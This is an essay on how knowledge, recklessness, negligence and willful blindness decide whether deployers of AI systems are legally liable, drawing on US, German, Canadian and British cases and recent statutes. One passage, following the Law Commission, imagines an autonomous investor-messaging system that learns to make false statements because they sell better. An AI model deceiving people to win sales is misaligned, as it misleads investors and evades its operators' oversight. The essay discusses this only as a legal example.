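# What deployers of AI systems must know before they are criminally or civilly liable

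## The mental states the law distinguishes, and the decisions deployers make

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures people or costs them money, courts look for a person or organisation to hold responsible. Nobody can sue or prosecute the system itself, because it has no legal personality, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales. One obvious candidate is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool or a bank with a chatbot. Whether a deployer has to pay compensation or face punishment often depends on what it knew, suspected or ought to have found out about the danger.

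Suppose two clinics use the same AI system, and at each clinic the system makes the same mistake and harms a patient. One clinic had tested the system, found that it sometimes makes this mistake, and used it anyway. The other had never tested it. If liability requires knowledge, the clinic that tested can be held liable, while the clinic that didn't may not be, although it took less care. If liability requires only that a reasonable clinic would have known, both may be liable. If knowledge is irrelevant, both are liable whether or not they tested.

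### Four mental states, and liability without any

The most useful vocabulary for these mental states comes from American criminal law. The *Model Penal Code* is a template statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Its provisions on culpability are its most influential part, according to the law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). Section 2.02(2) of the Code defines four terms for culpable mental states. New Hampshire's criminal code uses the same four terms in the same order in its section *General Requirements of Culpability*.

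A person acts *purposely* with respect to a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it. A fraudster who has a voice-cloning system phone pensioners and talk them out of their savings acts purposely with respect to their losses.

A person acts *knowingly* with respect to a result when he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it, and with respect to a fact when he is aware that the fact exists. He need not want either. For example, suppose a lender discovers that a software fault makes its scoring system reject every applicant from one district, but leaves the system running until the next quarterly update. The lender knowingly rejects the district's applicants in the meantime, even though it has nothing against them.

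A person acts *recklessly* when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on how to measure what a company knows, gives a good example. A self-driving car company sends its cars out in snow, although it validated the perception model only on sunny-weather data and its own winter simulations show a high error rate.

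A person acts *negligently* when he "should be aware" of such a risk and his failure to notice it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. The same paper describes a company that trains a diagnostic AI mainly on patients from one demographic group and never builds the tests that would show how it performs on everyone else. Without those tests, nobody at the company knows the system is poor when they choose to run it.

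Knowledge and recklessness differ in how likely the harm seemed to the defendant. Recklessness and negligence can concern exactly the same risk, and the difference is whether the defendant had noticed it. That matters a good deal in practice, because section 2.02(3) makes recklessness the minimum whenever a criminal statute is silent about fault: failing to notice is not a crime unless the legislature has made it one. (Many courts also treat willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of confirmation, as knowledge.)

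Recklessness requires that the risk be unjustifiable, not only that the deployer be aware of it. A tool that sometimes overlooks an emergency may still overlook fewer than the exhausted nurse it assists, and a hospital is not reckless merely because it measured the error rate and decided the tool was worth having. Testing the tool therefore does not automatically leave the hospital worse off, even under a standard that requires awareness.

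*Operationalising Extended Cognition* would also count a company as reckless if, like the clinic that did not test, it deploys a high-stakes system with no validation at all. Such a company may well have deviated grossly from good practice, but to establish recklessness under the Code, the prosecution must also prove that the company was conscious of the risk. A company that never thought about the risk was negligent under the Code's definitions.

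*Strict liability* requires none of the four mental states. The Code calls it "absolute liability", and section 2.05 confines it to minor violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. Civil law allows it more widely, notably in claims over defective products. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that its makers tested thoroughly, to every applicable standard, but that injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can work out why. The makers may not be liable in negligence, because they took all reasonable precautions. But if a nursery were running the robot, under a rule that makes whoever runs a robot strictly liable for the injuries it causes, the nursery would have to pay damages however careful it had been.

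German criminal law recognizes intent and negligence but not recklessness, and negligence is criminal only where a statute expressly makes it so. Courts must therefore classify a person who foresees a harm and carries on as either intending it or being negligent, and they use the concept of *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent, to decide. *Developments in German Criminal Law* (Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf, 2021) describes a person with conditional intent as one who seriously contemplates that his act may cause the harm and resigns himself to it. Someone who foresees the same harm but has reasonable faith that it will not happen is only negligent. A person can resign himself to a harm he does not want. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* recounts a case in which robbers strangled a man with a leather belt to subdue him, thinking his death possible and extremely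 unwelcome, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that they had killed with intent. Davaanyam and colleagues point out that resignation and reasonable faith would both fall within recklessness under the Model Penal Code. A German court faced with a deployer's bad test result would have the harder task of deciding whether the managers accepted that someone might get hurt or trusted that their safeguards would hold.

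### Criminal and civil cases

In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can seek a fine or, for individuals, prison. Most ordinary American criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners on generative AI and criminal liability. Prosecutors sometimes charge companies with crimes that require a less demanding mental state. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel-tank fire killed three people, but the jury acquitted. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead.

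AI makes the mental element harder to prove because a system can do things that nobody at the company has seen. The Law Commission gives an example under section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to induce someone into certain investment agreements by making a statement one knows to be false, or by being reckless about whether it is true. A company lets an autonomous AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns to make false statements because they sell better, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. The company knew the system was making statements but did not know about any particular false one, so proving knowledge is difficult. Proving recklessness would require showing that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and took it unreasonably, which may also be difficult if careful development had made the risk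 look remote. The company would have a much weaker defence if its own tests had shown the system making false statements.

In a civil case, the injured person sues, usually for compensation, and needs to prove the claim only on the balance of probabilities (called the preponderance of the evidence in the US). A few civil claims, such as knowing receipt of trust property, require knowledge. But the standard claim for accidental injury is negligence, and civil negligence is easier to prove than the Code's version because it requires only an ordinary lapse from reasonable care, not a gross deviation. A deployer can therefore lose a civil suit over conduct that no prosecutor would charge.

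In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin propose that civil law rely even less on mental states where AI is concerned. They worry that rules that require intention could shield the use of AI programs from liability, because these programs have no intentions in the human sense. They would instead hold the people who design, deploy and use the programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability.

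Yet even where compensation depends on an objective standard, what the defendant knew can matter for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish. In California, for example, section 3294 of the Civil Code, in the version FindLaw lists as current to January 2026, requires proof of "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice includes despicable conduct "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", which is close to recklessness. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide for employers, stresses that the plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a heavier burden than the usual preponderance. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have had the guilty state of mind or approved an employee's wrongdoing. So a test report that reached a director could help a plaintiff win punitive damages,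 even in a suit where carelessness is enough for compensation.

### Deployers, developers and what deployers decide

A developer builds or trains an AI system, and a deployer uses it. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). Its term for the developer is "provider", which is slightly broader because it also covers a firm that has a system developed for it and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that embeds another company's model in its customer-service chatbot is a deployer, not a developer. Just Security calls such a bank an "integrator".

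An AI company is both developer and deployer if it hosts its own model as a public chatbot, or if its engineers use the model at work before anyone outside can, which the industry calls internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). An internal system can also have powers that a public one lacks, such as running code on the company's own servers. Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment is unsettled. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds support for coverage in the Act's words about putting a system into service "for own use", subject to a narrow exception for systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo regards the question as open and that exception as complicated. For liability, the main practical consequence of combining the roles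 is that the people who find the flaws and the people who decide on use work for the same employer.

An ordinary deployer is in a different position. The Law Commission observes that a healthcare provider with an AI diagnostic tool has immediate control over its use, since it can stop using it, but may have had little control over its design. The provider's control consists of a few decisions. It decides whether to adopt the system, what safeguards to use, such as having a clinician check the output, and whether to test the system on its own patients. If staff or the developer raise a concern, or the results are poor for a week, it decides whether to keep using the system.

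The European Commission's *Article 26*, the AI Act's provision on deployers of high-risk systems, covers some of these decisions. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. They must suspend it if they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk, which is a lower threshold than knowledge. The duties do not include testing the system locally before they start using it. These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 and described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them. According to the annotated text of *Article 26*, they now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

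An *evaluation* is a test that someone runs to find out what an AI system does, how often it fails, or what harm it could cause. The term includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. Developers run evaluations too, but their results may not hold for a particular deployer. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* argues that validation has to mirror the conditions of use, because an error rate from one population is a poor guide to the error rate in another.

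### The hospital

A hypothetical case helps compare the rules. A hospital uses an AI triage tool to sort 100,000 arriving patients a year by urgency. A miss is an emergency that the tool marks as able to wait, and each miss causes $200,000 of harm. The tool probably misses one emergency per 10,000 patients, but there is a 5% chance that it misses one per 1,000 at this hospital, with its particular patients and records.

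| | Probable case (95%) | Bad case (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a year | 10 | 100 |
| Harm a year | $2 million | $20 million |
| Harm that human review would prevent | $1.8 million | $18 million |

Human review of the tool's decisions costs $3 million a year and catches 90% of the misses. In the probable case that is more than the harm it prevents, and in the bad case it is a bargain. A local evaluation costs $200,000 and would settle which case the hospital is in. It might consist of running the tool on the records of 10,000 past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows: about one miss would point to the probable case, and about ten to the bad one. (Whether liability gives the hospital a reason to leave the evaluation undone is a separate calculation.)

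Suppose the hospital is in the bad case, it runs the tool without review, and a patient dies after a miss. If the managers paid for the evaluation and read the result, there is a strong argument that they were reckless. If they skipped it knowing the 5% figure, recklessness would depend on whether a one-in-twenty chance of ninety extra misses a year is a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. If they never considered that risk, they were at most negligent, and the family's lawyers would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have looked into it. Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove what the managers knew or should have known.

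## The view that deployers should answer only for risks they knew of or consciously ignored

On this view, a deployer should be liable for a harm only if it was at least reckless about causing it. A hospital that never thought about its triage tool's error rate would not be liable for a patient's death, however obvious the risk looks afterwards.

### Blame, surprise and deterrence

One argument for the view concerns blame. Criminal punishment condemns people and can take away their liberty. According to Just Security, society therefore mostly reserves it for people who deliberately did something prohibited and spares those who were merely inadvertent. If a manager notices a danger and exposes patients to it anyway, people can reasonably blame her for that choice, but a manager who never noticed made no such choice, even if a more observant colleague would have seen the danger. This is a good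 argument about punishment but a much weaker one about compensation, because ordering a hospital to pay a widow's losses does not condemn anyone in the same way. If the hospital does not pay, the widow bears the loss, although she is not to blame either.

AI systems also surprise the people who run them. A generative model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so testers cannot always reproduce a failure, and it may have abilities that its creators did not expect. Holding a deployer responsible for behaviour that nobody could have foreseen seems unfair, but this is mainly an objection to strict liability, since negligence covers only what a reasonable deployer would have foreseen. It becomes an objection to negligence only if judges and jurors are bad at deciding what was foreseeable once they know what happened. After an accident, somebody can usually find a single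 log entry that indicated the risk. Hindsight is less likely to distort the judgment if the court must decide what the managers actually noticed at the time.

Liability for every error could also deter deployers from adopting systems that reduce harm. Suppose that nurses working without the triage tool would miss twenty emergencies a year, and that the tool misses ten. Adopting it spares patients $2 million of harm a year. But if the hospital must pay for every miss the tool makes, and only for its nurses' careless misses, it may save money by not adopting the tool, because most of the benefit goes to patients.

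AI companies and investors have made this argument about developers. In a letter on California's AI policy, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to spare smaller developers "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". A year earlier, investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had warned that the liability provisions of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, would stifle "Little Tech", according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. These are predictions by interested parties, and even if they are right, some deployments are bad enough that a rule ought to deter them. The triage example, like the argument from surprise, mostly counts against strict liability, because a hospital that took reasonable care in adopting the tool would not be liable for negligence.

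### Three fatal cases and one set of convictions

The prosecution of Ford shows how hard it can be to prove recklessness. Indiana argued that Ford's executives knew the Pinto's design was flawed and posed a substantial risk, but left it unchanged to save money. The jury acquitted Ford, and Just Security infers that the jurors did not think such knowledge and inaction amounted to criminal recklessness. That may be so, but juries do not give reasons, and this one may have doubted that the executives knew as much as Indiana claimed.

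In the Tempe case, the self-driving test car belonged to Uber, and the backup driver, who pleaded guilty in 2023, was streaming a television show. Just Security mentions no specific warning that Uber had ignored. It treats the March 2019 decision not to charge the company as a sign of how difficult such prosecutions are unless the harm was clearly foreseeable or the company disregarded a known risk. The decision is also relevant to people who check AI systems' output, because the only person charged was the backup driver, who was there as a human safeguard.

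The convictions arose from a fatal dog attack. Marjorie Knoller and her husband, both lawyers, kept two Presa Canarios, weighing about 150 and 130 pounds, in a San Francisco apartment. *People v. Knoller*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 2007, sets out what she had been told. The dogs' previous keeper warned her that they had killed sheep. A vet wrote that the dogs had no training, "would be a liability in any household" and reminded him of a recent attack in which a boy had lost an arm. A trainer recommended training and a choke collar, and neighbours told her husband to use a muzzle. Over the following months, the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs about thirty times. One dog bit Diane Whipple, who lived across the lobby, on the hand. Knoller admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle the larger dog. In January 2001 the dogs killed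 Whipple in the hallway.

The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, involuntary manslaughter and keeping a mischievous animal that killed someone. The courts then disagreed about how much she had to have known to be guilty of murder. The trial judge was sure she knew the dogs would badly hurt somebody, but he thought murder required awareness of a high probability of death. He believed her testimony that she had no idea the dog could do what it did, so he ordered a new trial on the murder count. The Court of Appeal held that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The state supreme court rejected both tests. It held that Knoller had to be aware that her conduct endangered life, "no more, and no less", and told the trial court to reconsider its order under that test. The dispute did not affect her manslaughter conviction, which carried a four-year sentence.

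The warnings explain the different outcomes better than the gravity of the harm does, since all three cases involved deaths. Knoller herself had received warnings about the same two dogs and the same kind of harm before she took them into the hallway, and precautions would have cost little. In the Ford case, prosecutors had to prove that a large company had known of and disregarded the risk in a design decision that weighed safety against cost. Just Security concludes that an AI developer would probably face a comparable risk of conviction only if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific, imminent and serious harm and then refused feasible safeguards. This reading is sensible, but it rests on a jury verdict, a charging decision and a murder appeal from three different states.

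The hospital's situation would be more like the case of the vet's letter if a manager read three incident reports in a month about patients with chest pain whom the triage tool had marked as able to wait, then turned down a cardiologist's request for human review of such cases. A line in the manual saying that the tool "may make errors" would be nothing like that letter.

### When a user commits the wrong

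Sometimes a user does the harm, such as a fraudster who writes his emails with a public chatbot. To convict the company behind the chatbot of aiding the fraud, prosecutors generally have to prove that it intended the fraud to succeed, which is harder than proving knowledge and much harder than proving recklessness. Two American prosecutions show the difference.

Backpage was a classified-advertising site that the US Department of Justice seized in 2018, calling it the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. According to the indictment, its staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation, and capped the number of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Two officers, including the chief executive, pleaded guilty and testified, and a jury convicted three others.

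A 2014 indictment alleged that FedEx had also been warned. It said drug regulators, drug-enforcement officials and Congress had told the company that online pharmacies were illegally shipping controlled drugs without valid prescriptions, and that FedEx kept delivering for them even after it learned of arrests and convictions. UPS settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial, and the government dropped the case four days later without explanation. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their distribution. He had also asked to hear from two federal agents who dealt with the company regularly and had never told it to stop. The case is weak authority because it ended without a ruling on the law. Still, Just Security's explanation of the contrast with Backpage is persuasive: FedEx gave the pharmacies the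 same service as everyone else, while Backpage shaped its service around the crime.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a civil claim. The plaintiffs said that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by ISIS because they knowingly hosted the group's content, promoted it through their algorithms and did too little to remove it. The Court rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounted in her separate opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that the *Taamneh* plaintiffs had not alleged that ISIS accounts got any special treatment, and that the connection between the platforms' conduct and the attack was remote.

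The defendant in *Cox* sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used for piracy. Sony pointed out that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, and an appeals court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the piracy, but not the amount of damages.

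On 25 March 2026 all nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that users infringe and failing to act is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seems to have discarded a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for over fifty years.

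Courts have good reason to be wary of basing liability on knowledge alone. Any company with millions of customers knows that some of them use its service to break the law. If that were enough, telephone companies would be accomplices to most frauds. But Cox knew more than this, since the notices identified particular connections. Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the majority's rule too rigid. She pointed out that the common law sometimes infers intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can count as intending to help. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who said that his last provider had dropped him for piracy.

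How much of this applies to AI is uncertain, because *Cox* is a copyright decision and Cox carried its customers' traffic, whereas a chatbot writes the fraudster's email. The Justice Department's public position is fairly protective of developers. In August 2025 a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said that developers of "neutral tools" should generally not answer for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. He was discussing digital assets but described the law as technology-neutral. None of this helps the hospital when its triage tool misses an emergency, because no user misused the tool and the family's claim concerns what the hospital itself did.

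### Texas and Illinois

Texas has written a subjective standard into a statute that covers deployers by name. Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 149 on 22 June 2025, as Alston & Bird (2025) report, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* gives as one of its purposes the protection of people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" of AI. Its main prohibitions are much narrower than that. As codified in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), they forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system

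- in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, other self-harm, violence or crime;
- "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class; or
- with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights.

For discrimination, the statute adds that a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. Suppose an employer audits its CV-screening tool, finds that it rejects applicants over fifty twice as often as younger ones, and keeps using it because it is fast. In the Model Penal Code's terms, the employer now knowingly rejects older applicants at a higher rate. To win under House Bill 149, the state would still need evidence that the employer meant to discriminate, though other discrimination laws may apply regardless. Texas therefore requires more than the view under discussion, which would require only knowledge or recklessness.

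Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, apart from some follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies, and private citizens cannot sue under it. A company has sixty days after notice to fix a violation before the state can go to court. Penalties then run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with daily penalties if the violation continues. The law also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through testing, including red teaming. This defence is odd for prohibitions based on intent, because a company usually knows what it intended without testing. It makes more sense if one employee has rigged a system and colleagues discover it.

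Illinois considered a bill that would have applied this standard to AI developers for the largest disasters. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, known as SB 3444, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the AI, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that only deploys someone else's model would get no protection.

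To qualify for the immunity, the developer must publish a safety protocol that includes a summary of its testing procedures, follow that protocol before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. These conditions do not apply if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the model and one it has already evaluated. So a developer generally needs more than ignorance of a risk to be immune. But the bill sets no standard for the quality of the tests, so a developer that carelessly overlooked a danger could meet the conditions and owe the victims nothing.

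OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Fortune (2026) reported in April. Anthropic's description overstates the bill's effect, since reckless developers would remain liable, as would any developer for smaller harms. By May OpenAI had retreated, telling the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill never got out of committee. Its last entry, dated 22 May 2026, records the bill's return to the Assignments committee. On 6 July Illinois adopted a different law, which requires large AI companies to have risk-mitigation frameworks and yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

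### Does the standard favour whoever looks least?

The main objection to the view is that deployers can increase their legal risk by learning about their systems' dangers. As with the two clinics, the deployer that tested its system is easier to sue or prosecute. A pure intent standard like the one in *Cox* avoids this problem, because a provider can read every notice it receives without adding to its liability. But the provider also has no legal reason to act on those notices. Sotomayor complained that Cox was now free to abandon its warnings and suspensions.

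People who hold the view can reply that the law already catches companies that have bad reasons for not looking for risks. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, not a test report that confirms it, so a deployer that suspects serious trouble and carries on can be reckless even if it has run no evaluations. If it strongly suspects the truth and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, many courts will treat it as having known. A deployer also can't stay ignorant just by declining to test, because other people will tell it about problems, as they told Knoller about her dogs.

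The reply works well where failures are visible and victims complain, but less well for the hospital. If its managers know only that there is a 5% chance of the bad case, they fall far short of strongly suspecting it, so deliberate ignorance is hard to establish, and even recklessness is open to argument. Yet the evaluation was clearly worth running. In the bad case, it would lead the hospital to introduce human review, which prevents $18 million of harm for $3 million, a net saving of $15 million. A 5% chance of that saving is worth $750,000, and the evaluation costs $200,000. The hospital may also never receive an outside warning. If the tool tells a patient to wait and she goes home and dies a week later, her family may have no idea that software was involved.

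If the managers never thought about the tool's error rate, neither recklessness nor deliberate ignorance applies. Someone who holds the view only about punishment can accept this result, because the family can still sue the hospital for negligence even though it escapes prosecution. The result is harder to accept if the same standard also governs compensation, as SB 3444 would have provided for developers in the worst disasters.

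## Deliberate ignorance treated as knowledge

People who think deployers should be liable only for risks they knew of or consciously ignored rely on the doctrine of willful blindness to reach deployers who choose not to look. How many deployers the doctrine covers depends on how strongly they must have suspected the truth and what they must have done to avoid confirming it. Courts have worked out these requirements mostly in cases about drug couriers.

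### From a secret compartment to a deep fryer

The best-known American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), whose facts Judge Andrew Kleinfeld retold in his separate opinion in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). A man in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell's friend declined to take part because "it didn't sound right". Jewell thought the car probably contained something illegal, but he looked in the glove compartment, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and concluded that the border officers wouldn't find anything either. He had noticed a secret compartment in the trunk, which held 110 pounds of marijuana, but did not try to open it.

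The law punished only knowing possession. According to 7Sage's *United States v. Jewell*, an edited version of the opinion, the trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided they found that his ignorance resulted entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". They convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the verdict. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as actual knowledge, so "knowingly" covers a person who lacks knowledge only because he consciously avoided it.

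Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code has a different test, which does not require a person to have avoided learning the truth. He knows that a fact exists if he is aware of a high probability that it does, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The provision covers facts but not results. The rate at which a triage tool misses emergencies is a fact, so a hospital that is aware of a high probability that the rate is bad counts as knowing that it is bad. A patient's future death is a result, so the Code still requires awareness that it is practically certain.

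Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson, with her mother and other relatives, when border agents at a checkpoint noticed a strong smell of perfume. They found 349.2 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets. Heredia had noticed a detergent smell before setting out and had not believed her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. She admitted suspecting drugs, because her mother was nervous and was carrying a lot of cash despite having no job. But she said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, and that by then it was too dangerous to pull over.

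Heredia argued that the jury should have had to find that her motive for staying ignorant was to have a defence. Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, held that the prosecution had to prove only that she was aware of a high probability of drugs and deliberately avoided learning the truth. He saw no need for a motive requirement to protect a driver who cannot safely stop, because such a driver has not avoided the truth deliberately. The court's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now has the same two elements. Under that instruction, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

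Kleinfeld would have upheld the conviction too, but he thought the majority had created a duty to investigate other people's crimes. He asked whether a man who suspects that his mother has marijuana in her suitcase must search it before carrying it for her. He also worried about FedEx, which knows that some of its packages must contain drugs but doesn't open them because that would take time and offend customers. Kozinski replied that a tiny percentage of illegal packages does not make it highly probable that any particular one is illegal, but that a carrier has to look if a package leaks white powder.

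Kozinski's reply also applies to a single AI error. A hospital that knows its tool misses one emergency in 10,000 does not, just from that, know that the tool has missed one in the waiting room. The reply is weaker for the miss rate itself, because that is one fact about one system and the evidence for it can build up over months.

The US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011) brought the doctrine into a civil case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to make deep fryers for an American company, so it bought a fryer made by SEB, a French firm, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started selling. SEB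 sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe, which requires knowing that the others' acts are infringing.

The appeals court thought it was enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court held that this was too lenient a test, but it upheld the judgment by eight votes to one, because the evidence also met a stricter test with two requirements:

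1. the defendant itself thought it highly probable that the fact was true; and
2. it took deliberate steps to keep from finding out.

Knowing of a risk does not satisfy the first requirement, and indifference to the risk does not satisfy the second, which calls for active efforts to avoid learning the truth. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, could see no reason for Pentalpha's chief executive to withhold information from the attorney except to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability.

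The Court stressed that willful blindness requires more than recklessness. A willfully blind deployer will nearly always have been reckless too, since it believed that a serious danger was highly probable and carried on. Proving willful blindness therefore adds little where recklessness is enough for liability, but it matters where a statute requires that the defendant acted "knowingly".

### A service that hid its users' files from itself

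Pentalpha kept its lawyer ignorant, but an operator can also use software to keep itself ignorant. Richard Posner (2003) found in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* that John Deep had done this with Aimster, his internet service for swapping music files. Aimster's software encrypted everything users sent one another, and Deep argued that he therefore could not know which songs they were copying.

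Posner, writing for a federal appeals court in Chicago, answered that "willful blindness is knowledge". In his view, Deep must have strongly suspected that his users were infringing copyright, and he could not escape liability by using encryption to avoid finding out. The court upheld a preliminary injunction that had shut the service down. (There had been no trial, so this was a ruling about who would probably win.)

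Posner accepted that privacy is valuable and that a messaging service may have good reasons to offer encryption. But he faulted Aimster for presenting no evidence that hiding the files from *the service itself* added important value or saved significant cost. AI deployers can often choose how much of a system's behaviour they record, so a useful test for them is whether recording less adds important value or saves significant cost.

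The *Aimster* decision is weaker authority on copyright than it used to be. Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox*, knowing about users' infringement has not been enough for contributory liability, so willful blindness to it can't be enough either. Aimster might still lose today, because its tutorial used only copyrighted songs as examples of what to share, which looks like encouragement. But the *Cox* majority did not discuss willful blindness, and Posner's reasoning about self-inflicted ignorance should still apply to claims where knowledge is enough.

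### Canada and Britain

The Supreme Court of Canada distinguished willful blindness from recklessness in *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985). According to the legal research company Alexi's summary, a reckless person is at fault for seeing a risk and going ahead, while a willfully blind person is at fault for "deliberately failing to inquire when he knows there is reason for inquiry".

The court returned to the subject in *R. v. Briscoe* (2010), which concerned the kidnapping, rape and murder of a 13-year-old girl. According to York University's *Prosecutorial Pragmatism in R. v. Briscoe* (2010), Briscoe drove the girl and the main attacker to a golf course, handed the attacker a pair of pliers and watched. His statements to the police indicated that he had not wanted to know what the other man planned. The trial judge found that Briscoe had helped but lacked the intention or knowledge the crimes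 required. Because the judge had not considered willful blindness, the Supreme Court upheld the order for a new trial. The legal blog post *Sentencing: Wilful Blindness* (2017) quotes the court's definition of willful blindness, which covers an accused whose suspicion is aroused to the point where he "sees the need for further inquiries" but who deliberately chooses not to make them.

This test is easier to satisfy than the one in *Global-Tech*. A person can see the need to inquire without believing that the suspected fact is highly probable, and choosing not to ask requires no active step. The test still excludes people who merely fail to ask. vLex's *R. v. Briscoe (M.E.) et al* (2010), a law-report summary, records the court's warning that a failure to inquire may be evidence of recklessness or criminal negligence, whereas willful blindness is "deliberate ignorance".

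British judges use the term "blind-eye knowledge" for deliberate ignorance that they treat as knowledge. The leading case, *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* (2001), concerned the *Star Sea*, a ship that an engine-room fire had damaged beyond economic repair. The insurers refused to pay. They did not allege that the owners actually knew the ship was unseaworthy when it sailed, only that they had blind-eye knowledge of it. Lord Scott compared this to Nelson deliberately putting his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that blind-eye knowledge requires a positive decision not to look. It found no proof that the owners had made one, so the insurers lost.

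Mr Justice Branson had explained the distinction in an earlier shipping case, *The Gloria* (1935). An owner may count as a party to his ship's unseaworthiness if he has reason to believe that it is unseaworthy and deliberately refrains from an examination that would confirm it, but not if he merely omits precautions against the possibility. Most deployers that skip evaluations probably resemble the owner who merely omits precautions.

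### Is avoiding the truth as bad as knowing it?

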